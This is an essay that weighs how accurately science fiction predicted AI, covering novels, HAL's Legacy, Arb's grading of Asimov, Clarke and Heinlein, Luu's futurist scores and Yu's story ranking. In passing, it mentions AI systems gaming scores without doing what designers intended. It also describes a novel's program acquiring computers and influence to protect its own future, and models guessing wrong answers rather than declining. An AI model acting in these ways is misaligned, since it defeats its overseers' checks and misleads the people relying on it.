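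Apart from the date, this is close to how developers make a large language model. They train it automatically for weeks or months, and they can't fully explain the result. In 2001 the forecast looked wrong. Dr. Dobb's noted that neural networks had never attracted a wide following, because they were hard to use in business and brought in too little money.

Robert Heinlein anticipated part of the later stage of training in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). Mike, the computer that runs a lunar colony, can't tell which jokes are funny. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how a technician offers to sort examples from Mike's file of more than 11,000 jokes so that Mike can work out the rule. A friend grades the same jokes separately, and when she and the technician disagree, Mike tends to side with her. Developers now use people's ratings in much the same way to teach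 a model qualities that nobody can define. But Mike had already become self-aware on its own when its owners added enough hardware, a much more familiar idea in science fiction.

Richard Powers's *Galatea 2.2* (1995) is about teaching a neural network to read. The narrator, a novelist also called Richard Powers, helps a scientist named Philip Lentz with a bet that they can train a network in ten months to write about literature as well as a student taking a master's exam. The early versions produce mostly nonsense. Powers names the eighth version Helen, reads books aloud to it and discusses them with it. When he lets it read about real violence in the news, it refuses to go on. It comes back for the exam but loses to the student, writing a few lines about not belonging in the world before shutting itself down.

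Powers was right that a network could learn language from examples, without anyone programming the grammar, that it would improve from version to version, and that it could discuss things it had never seen or touched. He did not foresee how much text this would take. A man who read aloud at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 300 days would get through about 22 million words. Developers now train models on trillions. No single teacher could read a model even a thousandth of that, so nobody has the relationship with it that Powers has with Helen, at least until the training is over. The novel's ending has also dated, because a leading model should have little trouble with the exam.

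Yu ranks Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) as the story most like today's AI. In it, a company called Blue Gamma grows digital animals called digients from artificial genomes and sells them as pets in a virtual world. Ana, a former zookeeper, teaches the young digients to talk and behave by rewarding and correcting them, and the company sells copies of those that turn out well. After Blue Gamma closes and the virtual world goes out of use, Ana and her colleague Derek spend years looking for the money to move their digients to a newer one.

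Chiang's account of the business is very accurate. Teaching a model is slow and expensive but copying it is nearly free, so a company trains it once and sells its services to millions of people. Chiang also foresaw that the product would go out of date and that some customers would mind. Like real models, his digients are good at some things and hopeless at others.

But the novella's main claim is that nobody can make a mind quickly. Ana concludes that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", so the common sense that comes from twenty years of living takes twenty years to acquire. This forecast has failed, at least for the kind of common sense that a conversation needs. In Chiang's defence, the experience arguably did take a long time to accumulate, since billions of people had it first and wrote some of it down.

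The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar mistake in his 1997 essay. He estimated that typing in everything HAL knows would take hundreds of person-centuries, and concluded that the only practical method was years of learning in a body. He backed Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was supposed to have a childhood and play with toys. Dennett was right that typing it all in was impractical, but developers found a third method, which was to have the machine learn by reading text.

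### Machines that write

Some authors imagined machines that could write, mostly as a joke about bad books. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the government owns these machines. A committee issues a general directive, a machine produces the novel, and a Rewrite Squad touches it up. Another machine, the versificator, composes sentimental songs for the working class, and Winston Smith hears a woman sing one so well that it is almost pleasant. Many people now write in a similar way, by giving a machine an instruction and tidying up the result. But Orwell's machines only shuffle ready-made plots, and he didn't foresee that ordinary people would have writing machines of their own.

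In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), Adolph Knipe, an engineer who can't get his stories published, notices that grammar follows strict rules and decides that a machine could apply them. He builds one, fills it with words and plots, and adds controls for style and pedals for passion. It soon produces a novel in a quarter of an hour. Knipe then pays successful authors to stop writing and let him use their names, and before long at least half the new fiction in English comes from his machine.

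Dahl was right that machine writing would be fast and cheap, that users would choose the style, and that authors would see it as a threat to their living. He was wrong that it would work from rules, which gave disappointing results for decades before developers got fluent prose by training models on examples. Authors now object that AI companies have used their books, whereas in the story Knipe needs only their names. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

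Stanisław Lem came closest to predicting what a writing machine would need. In a story from *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl wants to build an electronic poet. He reasons that the program in a poet's head comes from the poet's civilisation, which came from earlier ones, so he will have to include all of history. He reads twelve thousand tons of poetry, then has a machine simulate the world from the beginning. The finished machine can meet absurd demands, such as a poem about a haircut in which every word starts with the same letter. It drives other poets to despair and uses an enormous amount of electricity.

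Lem understood that a machine would have to absorb a culture before it could write well. Oddly, his inventor Trurl reads the poetry himself, then simulates the history of civilization to program the machine. Developers of real language models gave the poetry to the machine and found that they could skip the simulation.

Real machines can now write verse that many readers like. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by ten well-known poets alongside imitations by ChatGPT. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and on average they rated the imitations higher. Few of the readers were experts, and they may have preferred the imitations because those were easier to understand.

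### *HAL's Legacy*

MIT Press published *HAL's Legacy* to coincide with January 12, 1997, HAL's birthday in Clarke's novel. In the book, specialists compared HAL's abilities, one at a time, with the computing of the day. This was fair to the film because Stanley Kubrick and Clarke had consulted scientists and tried to get the details right. In a review also titled *HAL's Legacy*, Yee (1997) argued that most of Kubrick and Clarke's mistakes about AI were ones the field itself had made.

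The editor, David Stork, summed up the verdicts in an introduction reprinted in *HAL Origins*. The middle column below follows his summary, except for the detail about pauses, which comes from *2001 Double Take*, a Wired article by Garfinkel (1997).

| HAL's ability | Verdict in 1997 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Better than all but a few dozen grandmasters | Better than everyone |
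| Following speech | Good with one or two speakers; most products needed a pause between words | Phones follow ordinary speech |
| Speaking | Adequate for short phrases, unnatural in sentences | Often hard to tell from a person |
| Lipreading | Nowhere near HAL | Better than a professional in one test, but often wrong |
| Describing any scene | Overwhelmingly difficult | Routine, with strange mistakes |
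| Planning | Hard even with toy blocks | Agents often finish programming jobs that take a person a day |
| Language and common sense | Far short of HAL | Routine, with lapses |

The verdict on chess changed within months, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, had written the chapter on chess, and his main interest was how HAL plays. Early in its game against the astronaut Frank Poole, HAL makes a move that isn't the best available but sets a trap for a player of Frank's level. Deep Blue chose its moves as if its opponent would always find the best reply, and it examined up to 200 million positions a second. The film showed a machine playing as people do, which most researchers in the 1960s expected, and by 1997 it looked wrong about the method. It has looked less wrong since 2017, when DeepMind's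 AlphaZero, a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its rival's 70 million.

Murray Campbell's chapter also describes HAL's first error, which the chess grandmaster Larry Evans had pointed out in a 1990 article. HAL announces the winning line as "Queen to Bishop Three" when it should be "Queen to Bishop Six", and Frank resigns without checking. Kubrick may have planted the mistake, or a writer may have slipped. Either way, the scene is a good example of a person trusting a machine that is confidently wrong.

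Lipreading was the one ability Clarke thought implausible for 2001, but Kubrick kept the scene because the plot needed it. Garfinkel thought Clarke was probably right that a computer could never do it without sound. But in 2016 researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind trained a neural network to lipread using thousands of hours of BBC television. The network was less accurate than HAL, which had only two people to learn, but it got about half the words wrong in silent clips, while a professional lipreader got about three-quarters wrong.

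The specialists agreed that common sense was the main obstacle but disagreed about how to overcome it. Doug Lenat's company had spent more than thirteen years typing facts, such as that dead people stay dead, into a database called Cyc. Lenat hoped Cyc would be making surprising discoveries of its own by 2001. According to Hubbard's *Review of HAL's Legacy* (1997), Minsky expected something like HAL in four to four hundred years. Garfinkel, a journalist, predicted language understanding in "10 to 30 years", and ChatGPT appeared nearly 26 years later. None of them seems to have expected that a program could pick up so much common sense by learning to predict text.

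In 2017 Google researchers trained a network whose speech listeners rated almost as natural as recordings of a person, though no program at the time could hold much of a conversation. Joe Olive of Bell Labs had thought, reasonably but wrongly, that a machine would have to understand what it was saying before it could sound natural.

Stork guessed that describing scenes would be among the last mental tasks that computers did well. Leading models can now describe a photograph of a crowded station in seconds, but he may still prove right about the order in which computers learn to do such tasks well.

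### The standard machine and the real ones

AI has persuaded people better than expert humans in text conversations, although a cold machine ought to be bad at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. In another of the paper's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

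When the researchers then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, with about 50 words a message and a minute and a half between messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from giving people more information faster, which is how a cold, logical machine might be expected to argue. Fiction was wrong about whether such a machine could persuade people, but perhaps less wrong about how it would argue. People may also do better face to face, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test.

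The standard machine in these stories calculates and leaves new ideas to people, as in John Campbell's "The Last Evolution", where the machines need a human hunch. Yu found nothing about research discovery in any of his five highest-ranked stories. Yet in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to a Smithsonian headline that Boyle links to, so one might attribute it to long calculation rather than new ideas.

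OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers to many problems than they do now. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Science fiction's forecasts were least accurate about how often machines make mistakes. HAL calls itself "incapable of error", and Leinster's home computers are never wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.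 Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

The firm also measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. In its reports of October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gets 236 of the other 400 wrong and declines to answer 164, while a rate of 4% means it gets only 16 wrong. The large differences suggest that guessing depends on how a company trains its models and is avoidable.

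Real machines also make mistakes that fictional engineers would not expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also asked each question repeatedly, in groups of four close variants, and estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

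Even a small error rate lowers such a score sharply. A model that was right 98% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 72% of the time. The models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. People were tested on only one question from each group, rather than sixteen, and were right 91% of the time.

People and models failed at different things. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading words in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest categories. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual errors. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but Kelly and colleagues gave it 74% on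 the strict score for simple visual questions.

The researchers kept only questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so errors should be less common in ordinary use than in their results. But other tests also find that vision is weak. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles that require repeated looking, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

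In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. Robots in science fiction make the opposite mistake of taking people's words too literally.

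## Counting hits and misses

To find out how often science fiction was right about AI, somebody has to collect a large number of predictions, including the dull and forgotten ones, and count how many came true. Individual examples can be picked to support either conclusion, such as Murray Leinster's home computers as evidence of foresight or HAL's claim to be incapable of error as evidence against it.

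Most people don't count science fiction's hits and misses. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits Asimov with online education, Douglas Adams with ebooks and Clarke with the iPad, and calls the genre's record "formidable". It also credits Ray Bradbury with predicting that people would reach Mars, though it notes that only robots have got there so far.

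Hindsight selection, or remembering the stories that came true and forgetting the rest, can make almost anyone look like a good forecaster. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded the records of well-known futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to cite.

A list of failures can be just as selective. In February 1952, *Galaxy* magazine printed an article by L. Sprague de Camp on how badly earlier science fiction had predicted the future. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* points out the irony that the next article was Robert Heinlein's own list of predictions for the year 2000.

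### Arb's study of three writers

The largest count so far began when the economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at people famous for having been right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes how he tried to avoid this. He vaguely remembered that people talk about a "Big Three" of science fiction, so he searched for the phrase and took the names that came up, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He hoped their fame had little to do with their accuracy, since they were famous for entertaining readers.

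In 2022 he worked with Arb Research, a consultancy, which spent about eight weeks on the project. Its staff gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction. They searched the files for predictions by hand and with pattern-matching software, and contractors helped to grade what they found. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Predictions that had nothing to do with technology didn't count. Most of the rest had no date, so Arb usually assumed they had the same time horizon as the average of that author's dated predictions.

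Arb also calculated a score for each prediction by multiplying its relevance by its "smartness" in hindsight:

- Relevance is the logarithm of the number of years ahead, so a prediction for 100 years ahead counts twice as much as one for ten. Arb multiplied this by 0.66 if the prediction was partly about the economy and by 0.33 if it was partly about culture.
- Smartness is the grade, as a fraction of 2, multiplied by the difficulty, as a fraction of 5. A difficulty of 1 means that people generally knew the thing already, and 5 means that there was no trend to go on.

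For example, Clarke wrote in 1986 that robots would be helping to defuse bombs by 2019. Arb judged the prediction right and gave it a difficulty of 3, so its smartness is 0.6. Multiplying that by the logarithm of 33 years, about 1.52, gives a score of 0.91. If everyone had already known it in 1986, the score would have been only 0.30.

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Gavin Leech assessed the technology predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. If near misses count as wrong, Asimov was right 57% of the time, Clarke 48% and Heinlein 36%. Their average scores were much lower, at 22%, 14% and 11%, because a correct prediction earns little if it was easy. Leech concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

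Arb deliberately left out all the writers' fiction, so the percentages don't directly measure the accuracy of "Robbie" or *2001*. They are evidence of how well science fiction writers forecast when they mean to, and a writer could easily do better or worse when a prediction also has to serve a plot.

Forecasts and fiction are not completely separate, though. Many of Clarke's entries come from *July 20, 2019*, a 1986 book that includes imagined scenes set in 2019. In one, a machine asks a patient called Alma M. whether she hears voices. Arb treated this as a prediction of AI psychotherapists and marked it wrong.

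### The predictions about computers and robots

These are some of Clarke's predictions about thinking machines, with the verdicts from Arb's data. Arb judged the 1986 predictions by the state of the world in 2019.

| Clarke's prediction | Year made | Arb's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robots will explore under the sea | 1986 | Right |
| Robots will inspect nuclear power plants | 1986 | Right |
| Doctors will consult computers, which won't replace them | 1986 | Right |
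| Factories will have nobody on the production line | 1986 | Right |
| The first thinking machines may be grown, not constructed | 1960 | Right |
| AI will be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" | 1986 | Near miss |
| Computers that write programs will force thousands of programmers to retrain | 1986 | Wrong |
| Robots will work as companions | 1986 | Wrong |
| Robot valets will work in the home | 1986 | Wrong |
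| Only unintelligent machines can be malevolent | 1960 | Wrong |

Clarke's predictions about robots doing dangerous or unpleasant jobs held up well, but he did badly on robots in people's homes. Asimov made a similar mistake when he set a story about a robot nursemaid in 1998.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In Clarke's text, the factory of 2019 "won't have humans on the production lines". A few factories worked that way in 2019, but most did not. Arb summarized the prediction as "automated factories with human oversight", which is much easier to get right.

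Arb's verdict on Clarke's claim about malevolent machines may be too harsh, and it would be fairer to call the claim unresolved. Clarke wrote only that he was "almost tempted" to argue the point. Arb's counterexamples were AI systems that had found ways to score well without doing what their designers intended, and that kind of cheating doesn't require ill will.

Whether a forecast counts as a hit also depends heavily on its date. Clarke was wrong that programmers would have to retrain by 2019, but in September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions. A 33-year forecast that was seven years too early still failed, but it isn't worthless. By contrast, Clarke's prediction in the same book that airline passengers would routinely fly at twice the speed of sound is no closer to coming true than it was in 1986.

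Heinlein's main prediction about computers was that an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent through a giant radar network. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. After a reader objected that Heinlein meant central control, Arb agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous and paid a bounty for the correction. The reader thought the prediction was simply wrong, and that seems correct, since human controllers still direct air traffic.

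Asimov's record on robots is mixed. At the end of 1983, he described life in 2019 for the Toronto Star. A radio item on KRWG judged him fairly accurate about robots taking over repetitive assembly-line work and people having to retrain, but wrong to predict a mining operation on the Moon. Vice was less impressed by his idea that machines would leave people in a "society of enforced leisure", supported by a safety net. It added that people choose which old predictions to repeat for "their resonance, not their correctness".

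### Interplanetary travel, cash on delivery

One of Heinlein's predictions shows how much a verdict can depend on interpretation. In a list dated 1950, he wrote, "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery), and added that readers could have it when they paid for it.

Arb took Heinlein's prediction of cash-on-delivery travel to mean commercial travel that ordinary people could buy, and marked it wrong. This reading has some support, since people order cheap, routine things cash on delivery, and nearby in the piece Heinlein describes an elderly aunt who has moved to the Moon for her health.

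The novelist John C. Wright (2007), in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, takes the view that the technology was nearly ready and only the money was missing, and gives Heinlein's prediction a B. He notes that robot probes have visited other planets, and that people could go too if they were willing to pay. He also compares Heinlein with the experts of the time. In 1956 the incoming Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge", and his predecessor called it "bunk" two weeks before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

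Heinlein's later comments support both sides. In 1966 he wrote that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high", which suggests he had always counted government programmes. But he then wrongly predicted that space travel would be cheap by the end of the century.

All three verdicts are defensible. The prediction failed if Heinlein meant tickets for ordinary people by 2000. It came true if robot probes count as travel. If he meant that people could go once someone paid for it, the prediction is still open, because nobody has paid for a crewed trip to another planet. Arb's reading is probably the most natural, because Heinlein was writing for people who might one day want to go.

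Wright was replying to Justin Rye, who in 1997 had called Heinlein's whole list laughably inaccurate. Wright considered the list bold and accurate on the whole, though he gave four of its first eight predictions a D, his lowest grade. The two critics evidently agreed about many of the misses but disagreed about how good a forecaster Heinlein was.

### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's objections

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record looks "fine". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein unserious. He was especially impressed by Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books.

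He based this on predictions at least 30 years ahead. The table gives his counts, with the hit rate worked out in two ways.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Hit rate without the ambiguous group | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate with the ambiguous group as misses | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Right among difficult predictions with a clear result | 10 of 21 | 14 of 24 | 1 of 17 |

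Karnofsky used the higher rates. Luu calls this "rounding up" and objects that a near miss is still a miss. Some of the predictions in that group are ambiguous, though, so the correct rates by Luu's method are probably somewhere between the two rows.

Luu also thinks that some of Arb's entries aren't predictions at all. One that Arb marked right is a series of questions, such as whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting, so nothing could have made it wrong. Others are claims that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend will become somewhat more important. Arb admitted that the predictions were usually very vague.

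Other futurists did much worse when Luu graded them. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people he already knew to be good or bad, and he graded their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting very rapid progress, got 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Patrick Dixon got 10%, the highest score among those with enough clear predictions to grade.

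Kurzweil's admirers have claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu graded the same list that one of them had cited and got 7%. The gap comes from how generously graders interpret the predictions. For example, Kurzweil expected telephones to translate conversations by the early 2000s. A generous grader can count this as correct because phones do it now, while Luu marks it wrong because the technology was still hopeless in 2010.

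A third attempt to grade Kurzweil shows that the score also depends on how the ratings are combined. Volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from "true" to "false", and 12% of all their ratings were "true". But the volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip, so Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead. By that method, three of the 105 predictions were "true", or about 3%.

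Luu found that the three science fiction writers did significantly better than the futurists, even with near misses counted as misses. This gives only weak support to Arthur Clarke's claim that reliable prophets read or write science fiction, because the comparison is unfair. The futurists often made precise claims with dates, which are easy to get wrong, and different people graded the two groups by different rules.

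Luu's grading has weaknesses. He did most of it alone, and he picked his examples of good forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the results. The best of these forecasters knew their subjects in depth. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about the software industry, got about half of his predictions right.

Strict grading is best for someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast. Karnofsky instead wanted to know whether people can say anything useful about the distant future. He argued that even a 50% chance of being right about advanced AI would be enough reason to take the subject seriously. For that purpose, a prediction that comes true a few years late is still a partial success.

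### Base rates

A hit rate means little without a base rate, which is how often predictions of the same kind and difficulty come true. Suppose two people each make 100 predictions and get 50 right. One predicts things that happen about 80% of the time, such as an existing trend continuing for another year, so 50 hits is well below the 80 we would expect. The other predicts things that happen about 10% of the time, so 50 hits is five times the expected number.

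The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting cautiously against people who expected something dramatic. This takes good judgement, but it would never have led anyone in 1946 to predict computers in people's homes.

The nearest thing to a base rate for Asimov and Clarke is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later study judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate, almost the same as Karnofsky's figures for Asimov and Clarke. This suggests that the two science fiction writers did about as well as professionals, though the comparison is rough because the forecasts may not have been equally difficult.

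The professionals were also far too confident. By their own account, they probably accepted between 90% and 95% of the forecasts on their list. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky then helped run, concluded that they were overconfident even if they meant only that most of the forecasts had a good chance of coming true. Nobody can run the same check on the science fiction writers, because they rarely gave probabilities.

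Arb's difficulty ratings are another substitute for a base rate. They make Heinlein's record look much worse, because he got only one of 17 difficult predictions right and did better with safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel. But the graders already knew how the predictions had turned out, and someone who has carried a phone for years may find it hard to judge how strange that idea seemed in 1964.

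A change in difficulty rating can also move a prediction into or out of a very small group. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered its difficulty from at least 4 to 3, which removed it from Karnofsky's strictest category, although Karnofsky still thought it one of Clarke's best. Asimov got five out of six in that category, or 83%, and would have scored 67% if one of those five had been judged a miss.

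The choice of writers may also be less neutral than Karnofsky hoped. Readers may have stopped admiring authors whose imagined futures soon looked silly, in which case the Big Three became famous partly because they forecast better than rivals who are now forgotten.

### Yu's ranking of stories

James Yu's ranking of November 2026 does use fiction. Yu broke the recent history of AI into fifteen features and gave each story up to five points for each one. The features fall into three categories:

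- Creation: how the machine learns, its training data, the effect of making it bigger, its improvement through successive versions, and the use of human feedback.
- Capabilities: language, uneven abilities, creative work, research discoveries, handling images and sound as well as text, and the order and speed of progress.
- Deployment: how people get access to it, whether it can use tools, the business of selling it, and its effects on society.

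The top five are very close together, with scores out of 100:

| Story | Score |
|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 61 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 60 |

*Avogadro Corp* is the least familiar example and perhaps the most surprising. In it, a company builds a program that suggests how to word an email to get the reply the sender wants. The program learns from a huge number of past emails and starts to acquire computers and influence to protect its future. In Robinson's *Aurora*, a starship's computer learns to tell a story because an engineer keeps criticising its drafts.

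Liu's story is about an AI trained on human writing, which counts as a full hit for training data. But large language models already existed in 2020, so some of this is description rather than prediction.

The ranking's main weakness is that one person chose the features after the event. The exact order also depends on how much each category counts. The published totals fit weights of 40% for creation, 35% for capabilities and 25% for deployment. If the three categories counted equally, Chiang would still come first, but *Avogadro Corp* would rise from fifth to second and Liu would drop to joint fourth.

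None of the fifteen features covers the machine's goals or obedience, so a story about a machine that takes its orders too far gets no credit for that, however accurate it was. Stories also lose no points for false claims. Chiang's novella gets two points out of five for the order and speed of progress, even though its central claim, that nobody can make a mind quickly, has proved false for ordinary conversation.

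Yu makes modest claims for the exercise. He agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts, and says he was curious which stories had got it right.

### *AI 2027*

A more recent story is easier to grade because its events are dated. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about an invented company whose AI takes over more and more of its own research and far exceeds human ability by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the things it could measure was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on track. This is a good result for a story, but the team graded its own work, and so far it has covered only the opening, which looked less than a year ahead.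 The claims that made the scenario famous can't be graded yet. The plot also had to follow a single timeline, and several team members expected the events to take somewhat longer.

### What a fair test would look like

Nobody seems to have carried out a fair test of whether science fiction predicted AI better than other writing did. It would not be very complicated:

1. Researchers take a catalogue of stories about thinking machines from a fixed period, such as 1930 to 1969, and choose 200 at random. Most would be stories that nobody remembers.
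2. People who don't know how the predictions turned out write down every claim that each plot depends on, as specifically as the text allows.
3. The researchers do the same with magazine articles, lectures and books in which scientists and journalists of the same years tried to predict the future of computing.
4. They mix the two sets of claims together and remove the names. Several graders, who don't know which claims came from fiction, then judge each one as borne out, failed or open.
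5. The researchers compare the hit rates for claims of similar date and specificity.

The second step is the hardest, because anyone doing it already knows how computers turned out. Researchers could at least have different people extract the claims and grade them. They could also use a language model trained only on text from before the stories appeared, so that its training data wouldn't include the outcome.

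Language models may make such a test practical. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer gave a model Asimov's Toronto Star article, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found ten and gave seven of them the same grade as Arb. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because it had instructions to look only for predictions about technology. Finding the assumptions behind a plot would be harder, since Asimov stated his predictions openly in the article.

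The test would also need a fairly large sample. If the true hit rates were 45% for fiction and 35% for nonfiction, researchers would need about 370 claims with a clear verdict from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably need more, because claims from the same story tend to be right or wrong together, as do claims from a magazine whose editor was as influential as John Campbell.

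Many of the most interesting claims, such as the warning in *Colossus*, couldn't be scored yet because their conditions haven't been met. The hit rate would depend mostly on simpler claims about what machines can do and how people use them. A high score on those would be some reason to take a writer's warnings more seriously, but skill at predicting telephones may not carry over to predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

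## Whether stories bring about what they describe

Some stories may have helped cause the events that seem to confirm them, because engineers read science fiction and developers now train AI systems on it. Counting hits and misses treats stories as if, like weather forecasts, they had no effect on what they predict.

Hugo Gernsback, who in 1926 founded the first magazine devoted to science fiction, thought much of the point of the genre was to describe devices that nobody could build yet, so that engineers would read the stories and work out how to build them. In 1952 he proposed provisional patents for authors. Clarke claimed that by writing about space flight, he and his colleagues had "brought its realisation nearer by decades".

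### Builders who cite fiction

The best-known example in robotics is Joseph Engelberger, who read Asimov's robot stories as a student and credited them with inspiring him. He co-founded the company that built the first industrial robot, an arm that General Motors put to work in 1961. But George Devol invented the arm and applied for a patent in 1954, two years before he met Engelberger at a cocktail party. Somebody would probably have built it even if Asimov had never written about robots. The arm itself owed little to the stories, since it was bolted to the floor and had no laws of conduct. Engelberger's part was to find money and customers for it, and reading about helpful robots when he was young may have made him more willing to try.

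In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could chat aloud in a warm, playful voice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the AI Samantha in the film *Her*, said that he had asked her to voice the system and that she had refused. She thought one of the voices sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI withdrew that voice but said it belonged to another actress, whom the company had cast before approaching Johansson.

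*Her* (2013) probably influenced how OpenAI presented its voice assistant. But OpenAI hardly needed the film to think of a talking machine, because Apple had put Siri on its phones in 2011. Spike Jonze, the film's director, has said he got the idea from trying an online chat program years earlier, so technology also influenced the film.

Engelberger and Altman named the works themselves, but such testimony can mislead. For years people repeated that Martin Cooper, who led the development of the first handheld mobile phone, took the idea from the communicators in *Star Trek*. In 2015 Cooper said that the story was exaggerated and that he had gone along with something he didn't believe. A resemblance alone is even weaker evidence of influence. Gernsback described something much like radar in a 1911 story, but Robert Watson-Watt, who developed radar in Britain, didn't know about the story and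 was astonished when someone showed it to him.

The novelist Charles Stross accepts that science fiction influences the people who build technology, and wishes it didn't. In a November 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", he argued that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos had absorbed plans for space colonies and superintelligent machines from the science fiction of their youth, along with some of the politics of its writers and editors. The title comes from an internet joke in which a company announces that it has built the terrible machine from a novel that warned people not to build it. Stross said that writers like him are entertainers trying to earn a living, and that nobody should use their work as a guide to the future. His complaint is similar to Lepore's about misread warnings, but he also blames the stories.

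His argument is most convincing for projects with no obvious customer, such as a colony on Mars. It is less convincing for large language models, because several companies developed them at about the same time, all by training bigger networks on more text, and had ordinary commercial reasons to continue. If Altman had never seen a film, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a few years. Fiction may have affected the date, though. When OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to build machines as capable as people, many researchers still found that goal faintly embarrassing, and having grown up with the idea may have helped the founders pursue it.

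A few famous cases can't show how often science fiction influences technology. Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Consumers' reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development*, tried to measure this influence using *Black Mirror*, a British television series about new technology going wrong. They tracked Twitter posts about the technology in its episodes and daily filings of related patents. After the first broadcast, interest on Twitter changed significantly in most cases, but patent filings did so in only some.

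The researchers suggest that a firm can learn from viewers' reactions to the programme whether people would want such a product, which makes it less risky to develop. They don't suggest that engineers copied the programme.

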